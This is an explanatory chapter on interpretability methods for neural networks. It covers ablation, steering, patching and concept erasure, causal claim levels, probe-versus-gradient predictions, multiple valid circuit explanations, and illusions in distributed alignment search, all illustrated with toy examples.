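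*Representation biases* offers two explanations for the convergence researchers observe between models' representations. Models may converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every model's representations. Or there may be limits on which representations can solve a task efficiently, or on which ones training can reach. Comparing models on inputs that share easy features and differ only in harder ones would help distinguish these explanations.

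## Testing features by changing them

We can distinguish network B from network C by changing the second number in the activation (s, 3c), because only C's answer depends on that number. Analyzing the activations isn't enough, since both networks have the same ones. Such changes are called interventions. Researchers make them in several ways, and the results support different claims.

### Four ways to change an activation

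All the methods in the table run a network up to a chosen layer, change part of the activation there, and let the later layers compute an output from the result. The input, the weights and the rest of that activation stay the same.

| Method | The change | What a different output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set the target to zero, or to its average over many inputs | The network needed the target's normal value |
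| Steering | Add a multiple of a direction | Moving along this direction can control the output |
| Patching | Give the target the value it had on another input | The output follows the difference between the two values |
| Concept erasure | Remove the directions from which a linear probe can read a concept | The output depends on something in those directions |

Suppose network C receives a red circle. Its activation is (−1, 3), and it wrongly classifies the circle as a square. Ablation sets the second number to 0, which changes the output to 0. That is neither answer, so C's classification depends on the second number. Patching replaces this number with the one from a blue circle, which gives (−1, −3), and C then outputs "circle". Patching is more informative than ablation because it shows that the answer changes to match a value taken from another input. Steering can also flip the answer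 by adding −4 or −100 to the second number, but adding −100 gives −97, and no input produces a value near that.

A direction that controls the output may not be one the network uses. In the earlier tests, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random ones edited facts almost as well as fully trained SAEs. Ablation can also make a direction the network uses look unused. Ablating a latent does nothing if the latent is never active, as with 77 percent of the latents in one poor SAE. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions evidence that some parts of a language model become active only when another part is ablated, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the ablated part normally does nothing.

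Concept erasure removes a direction v of length 1 by subtracting the activation's component along it:

new h = h − (v · h)v

Researchers can train a new probe on the result and repeat the step until no linear probe can detect the concept. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, point out that such tests assume the removal takes out everything the network encodes about the concept. The removal may miss some of it. For example, a linear probe can't detect the earlier "matched" property (being a red square or a blue circle) in the activation (s, c), so linear erasure would leave that information in place, and a later layer could still compute the property.

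Erasure can also remove too much. In an earlier example, most of the "red" pictures were squares, which gave a concept vector of about (0.09, 0.11). Erasing this direction from network B's activation changes the first number for a red square from 1 to about −0.9, so B's output becomes "circle". The output for a blue circle flips too. B would seem to depend on colour, although its readout ignores the second number.

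### Three levels of causal claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a language model that refuses some requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal from this layer |
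| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this one case |

Evidence at one level does not establish claims at a higher level. For example, reversing the sign of the second number in network C flips every output. But if red and blue are equally common, C still outputs "square" half the time, so an experimenter who recorded only the average would see no effect.

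A network is easier to study this way than a patient, because researchers can rerun it on the same input with a single change. But the result still depends on what else they keep fixed, and it may not apply to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating a sufficient cause as a necessary one. Suppose a network stores shape twice, as (s, s), and answers "square" if either number is positive. When the input is a circle, patching in either number from a square changes the answer to "square", so each number is sufficient. When the input is a square, patching in either number from a circle doesn't change the answer, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ran only the first experiment, on only one of the numbers, might conclude that the network represents shape only there. Patching in both directions would show that the number isn't necessary.

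In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged the strength of a claim mainly by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so some of these claims may reflect loose wording rather than mistaken conclusions.

### Why natural inputs can leave an effect open

Interventions take time, so researchers often choose which SAE latents to steer or ablate by how closely the latents' activations track a behaviour on ordinary inputs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs on such inputs do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

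Suppose that every square in the data is red and every circle is blue. The only activations of networks B and C are then (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Let F be the function that turns an activation h into the output. The proof constructs a second function that gives the same outputs on the data and responds differently to a change:

1. Find the directions that lead from one observed activation to another. In the example there is only one, (1, 3).
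2. Choose a direction ζ at right angles to all of them, such as (−1, ⅓).
3. Define a new function, F′(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h₀), where h₀ is any observed activation.
4. For every observed activation, h − h₀ is at right angles to ζ, so the added term is zero. F and F′ therefore give the same outputs on all the data, and every correlation, probe or statistical test gives the same result for both.
5. Now add a change u to the activation. The effect under F′ differs from the effect under F by ζ · u. If u lies even partly outside the observed directions, some choice of ζ makes this difference any number we like, positive or negative.

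If F is network B's readout, which returns the first number, then F′ returns a third of the second number, which is network C's readout apart from the scale. Adding (0, −6) to a red square's activation does not change the output of F, but it lowers the output of F′ from 1 to −1.

The theorem assumes that F could be any function in a broad class, which must include every function made by adding a linear term to F. The effect can still be found for a particular network, because anyone with access to the weights can make the change and observe the result, or estimate it from the gradient. More varied inputs also help. If shape and colour vary independently, the observed directions fill the plane, and B and C give different outputs.

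In practice, there can be few observed directions. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, so each group in their evaluation had at most eleven prompts and therefore at most ten independent directions. Almost all of a typical steering change lay outside these directions. With larger groups, less of the change would presumably lie outside them.

### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

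A probe can also mispredict an effect when the inputs do cover the relevant directions. A linear probe implies a prediction, which is its slope multiplied by the average change in the quantity it reads. Guo and colleagues compare this with a prediction from the gradient:

gradient prediction = average of u · ∇F(h)

Here the change u may differ from input to input, as it does in ablation. They prove that the gap between the two predictions always splits into three parts:

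probe's prediction − gradient prediction = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The curvature term (which the paper calls the Stein residual) arises because the probe fits one straight line across all inputs, while the network's sensitivity may vary between them. The omitted-variable term arises when the quantity the probe reads is correlated with something the intervention doesn't change. The covariance term arises when the size of the intervention's change is correlated with the network's sensitivity across inputs. The table gives the paper's example of each term, and we have added the actual effect.

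| Main source of the gap | Activations | Output | Change | Probe's prediction | Gradient prediction | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers, (x, x) | The second number | Add 1 to the first number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the last row, the probe is exactly right and the gradient is wrong, because the gradient is reliable only for small changes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the gradient works better for real ablations.

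Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method, which ranks latents by how their activations vary with the output, selected 39 of them. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured their own method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

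The overall results are better evidence. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored worse than guessing only because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there, even if the latent is active at earlier words.

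The gradient also did better in a comparison that doesn't depend on this counting rule. Its predictions had average correlations of 0.57 to 0.97 with the actual effects, compared with −0.05 to 0.42 for the probe's. Probes that averaged over all positions rarely predicted zero effect, but they still predicted the opposite direction from the gradient in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

The gradient's estimate matched the effect of small steering changes almost perfectly, but for most latents it was off by more than half when the change was five times the latent's largest observed activation.

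### Many explanations with perfect scores

Interventions can answer questions that natural inputs leave open, but they don't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two binary digits.

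Researchers first searched a neural network for circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections that still give the right answers after everything else is removed. The network contained 85 perfect circuits.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. One neuron can often be read in several ways. If a neuron adds the two digits, its values for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Treating values above 0.5 as "on" makes it an OR gate, and treating values above 1.5 as "on" makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

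Their other strategy was to choose an algorithm and look for its intermediate steps in the network. One way to compute XOR is to compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", then answer 1 only if the first is true and the second is false. If we run this algorithm on (0, 0) but use the value of "X or Y" from (1, 0), the answer changes from 0 to 1. If some neurons in the network store "X or Y", patching their values from (1, 0) into (0, 0) should have the same effect. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

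Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match the intermediate steps of just two candidate algorithms to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. The count excludes matches that only narrowed the range of activations in another match.

These totals include many explanations that differ only in which neurons they involve, so the number of different algorithms is smaller. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. But the problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four gates didn't reduce them significantly further.

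Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search a large network exhaustively.

### Distributed alignment search

A network may store a step of an algorithm along a direction that involves many neurons, rather than in particular neurons. Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search to find such directions.

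Suppose a network receives four objects and reports whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. A researcher suspects that the network evaluates the first statement as a separate step. To test this, the researcher rotates a layer's activation and assigns some of the rotated numbers to that step. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the assigned numbers from one input's rotated activation into the other's, rotates the changed activation back and lets the network finish.

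For example, if both pairs are unequal in the first input, the correct answer is "yes". If the first pair is equal in the second input, copying the result for that pair into the first input's computation should change the answer to "no". Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the outputs match the algorithm's for as many swaps as possible. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

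The search looks for any direction that produces the right outputs, and Makelov and colleagues show that the direction it finds can do so through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second would if it weren't always 0. The table shows the result of patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the input 5 into the input 1.

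| Run | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched network outputs 5, as if the direction (1, 1, 0) carried the input to the output, but in a normal run the third number does this. The first number differs between the two inputs, and patching moves part of that difference into the second number, which then changes the output.

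Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model supplies "Mary". Earlier research had traced a signal in the model that marks which of the two names to ignore, based on its position. Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to look for this signal in two places in layer 8. One was the MLP, a block of neurons that seemed to play little part in the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

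| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect the output. These dimensions make the illusion possible. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

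### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct answer. In the network that copies its input, the third number carries the signal. Yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that can't affect the output, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even this direction as an illusion.

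They also argue that a method that flips only 4.2 percent of answers has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter a great deal without changing the final answer by itself.

The objection to the test is sound, but other evidence suggests that the MLP as a whole does not carry the signal. When Makelov and colleagues patched all of its neurons at once, the preference for the right name didn't fall at all. This could also happen if the MLP contained two copies of the signal that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely because their analysis suggests that such directions exist in nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a feature.

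Another warning sign is that the patched activation, (3, 2, 1), never occurs naturally, but this is not conclusive on its own. If all squares in the data are red, changing only the colour of a square in network B also produces an activation that never occurs naturally, yet that change is the test that distinguishes B from C.

### Alignments that fit any network

Alignment search normally allows only rotations and mirror images of the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any reversible transformation. They prove that every algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

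- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs always have different activations, in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show why this is possible. A flexible enough transformation can identify the input that produced an activation, look up what the algorithm would output after a swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the transformation performed.

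The theorem guarantees only that such a transformation exists, but Sutter and colleagues could often train one. They used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. When the transformations were flexible, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, even though they couldn't do the task. Simpler transformations gave much lower accuracy on random models, and the accuracy rose as the models learned the task.

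Training didn't always succeed. In the task with four objects, accuracy for a candidate algorithm that first copies the first object stayed near 50 percent on new inputs, even with the flexible transformation. After training on only 1,000 examples, the transformation exceeded 99 percent accuracy on those examples, apparently by memorising them.

### Narrowing down the explanations

New inputs can expose this kind of memorisation, but only if they leave out the details that could have been memorised. Sutter and colleagues had tested the random language models on new sentences that contained names from the training data. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with a random model. On the trained model, the flexible transformation still reached 100 percent, and a linear one did reasonably well. This suggests that the alignment with the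 trained model reflects something the model learned.

Restricting the transformation to a rotation also helps, because a rotation can't memorize an answer for each input. But this is justified only if the network stores the relevant steps along straight directions, and some features, such as the days of the week, don't fit that description well. Allowing only linear transformations can therefore miss steps the network performs, but allowing more flexible ones can give false evidence of steps it doesn't perform. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Even linear transformations sometimes reached a higher accuracy than the language model itself did on the task, so an untrained network is a useful baseline here too.

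Combining tests gives stronger evidence than perfecting one. The case for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is good partly because a different method supports it. Without using alignment search, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction would most strongly shift the attention of later parts of the model from one name to the other. Patching this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5 percent. Simplicity is a less useful guide. Méloux and colleagues report that it could not narrow the explanations of their networks to one, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron.

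Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state their assumptions and test at least one of them. Researchers who use patching assume, for example, that the chosen parts account for all routes to the output and that patching doesn't activate a normally inactive route. Lin and Liu's two reviewers found no section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. In a check of the main text of ten papers, none had a dedicated section, though six discussed some of their assumptions.

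### The pragmatic reply

Another response is that explanations don't need to be unique. Wu and colleagues defend alignment search by arguing that it helps people predict and control what a network does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge their progress by success on well-chosen practical tasks.

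How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the question. Any explanation of XOR has to involve both digits, because changing either one always changes the answer. So someone who only wants to know which digits the network uses can ignore the thousands of ways to label its neurons. The choice of labels does matter for finding out whether the network computes "X or Y" along the way, because only some of the explanations include that step.

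Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task is informative only if it carries over to new situations, so researchers must rule out other explanations that would succeed on the same task and fail later. For example, they mention that probes on SAE latents have failed when the data changed. If every square is red and every circle is blue, "it uses shape" and "it uses colour" predict network C's answers equally well. Adding (−2, −6) to a red square's activation turns it into a blue circle's, and both explanations correctly predict that the answer will flip. Someone who relied on "it uses shape" would find the mistake only when the network received a blue square.
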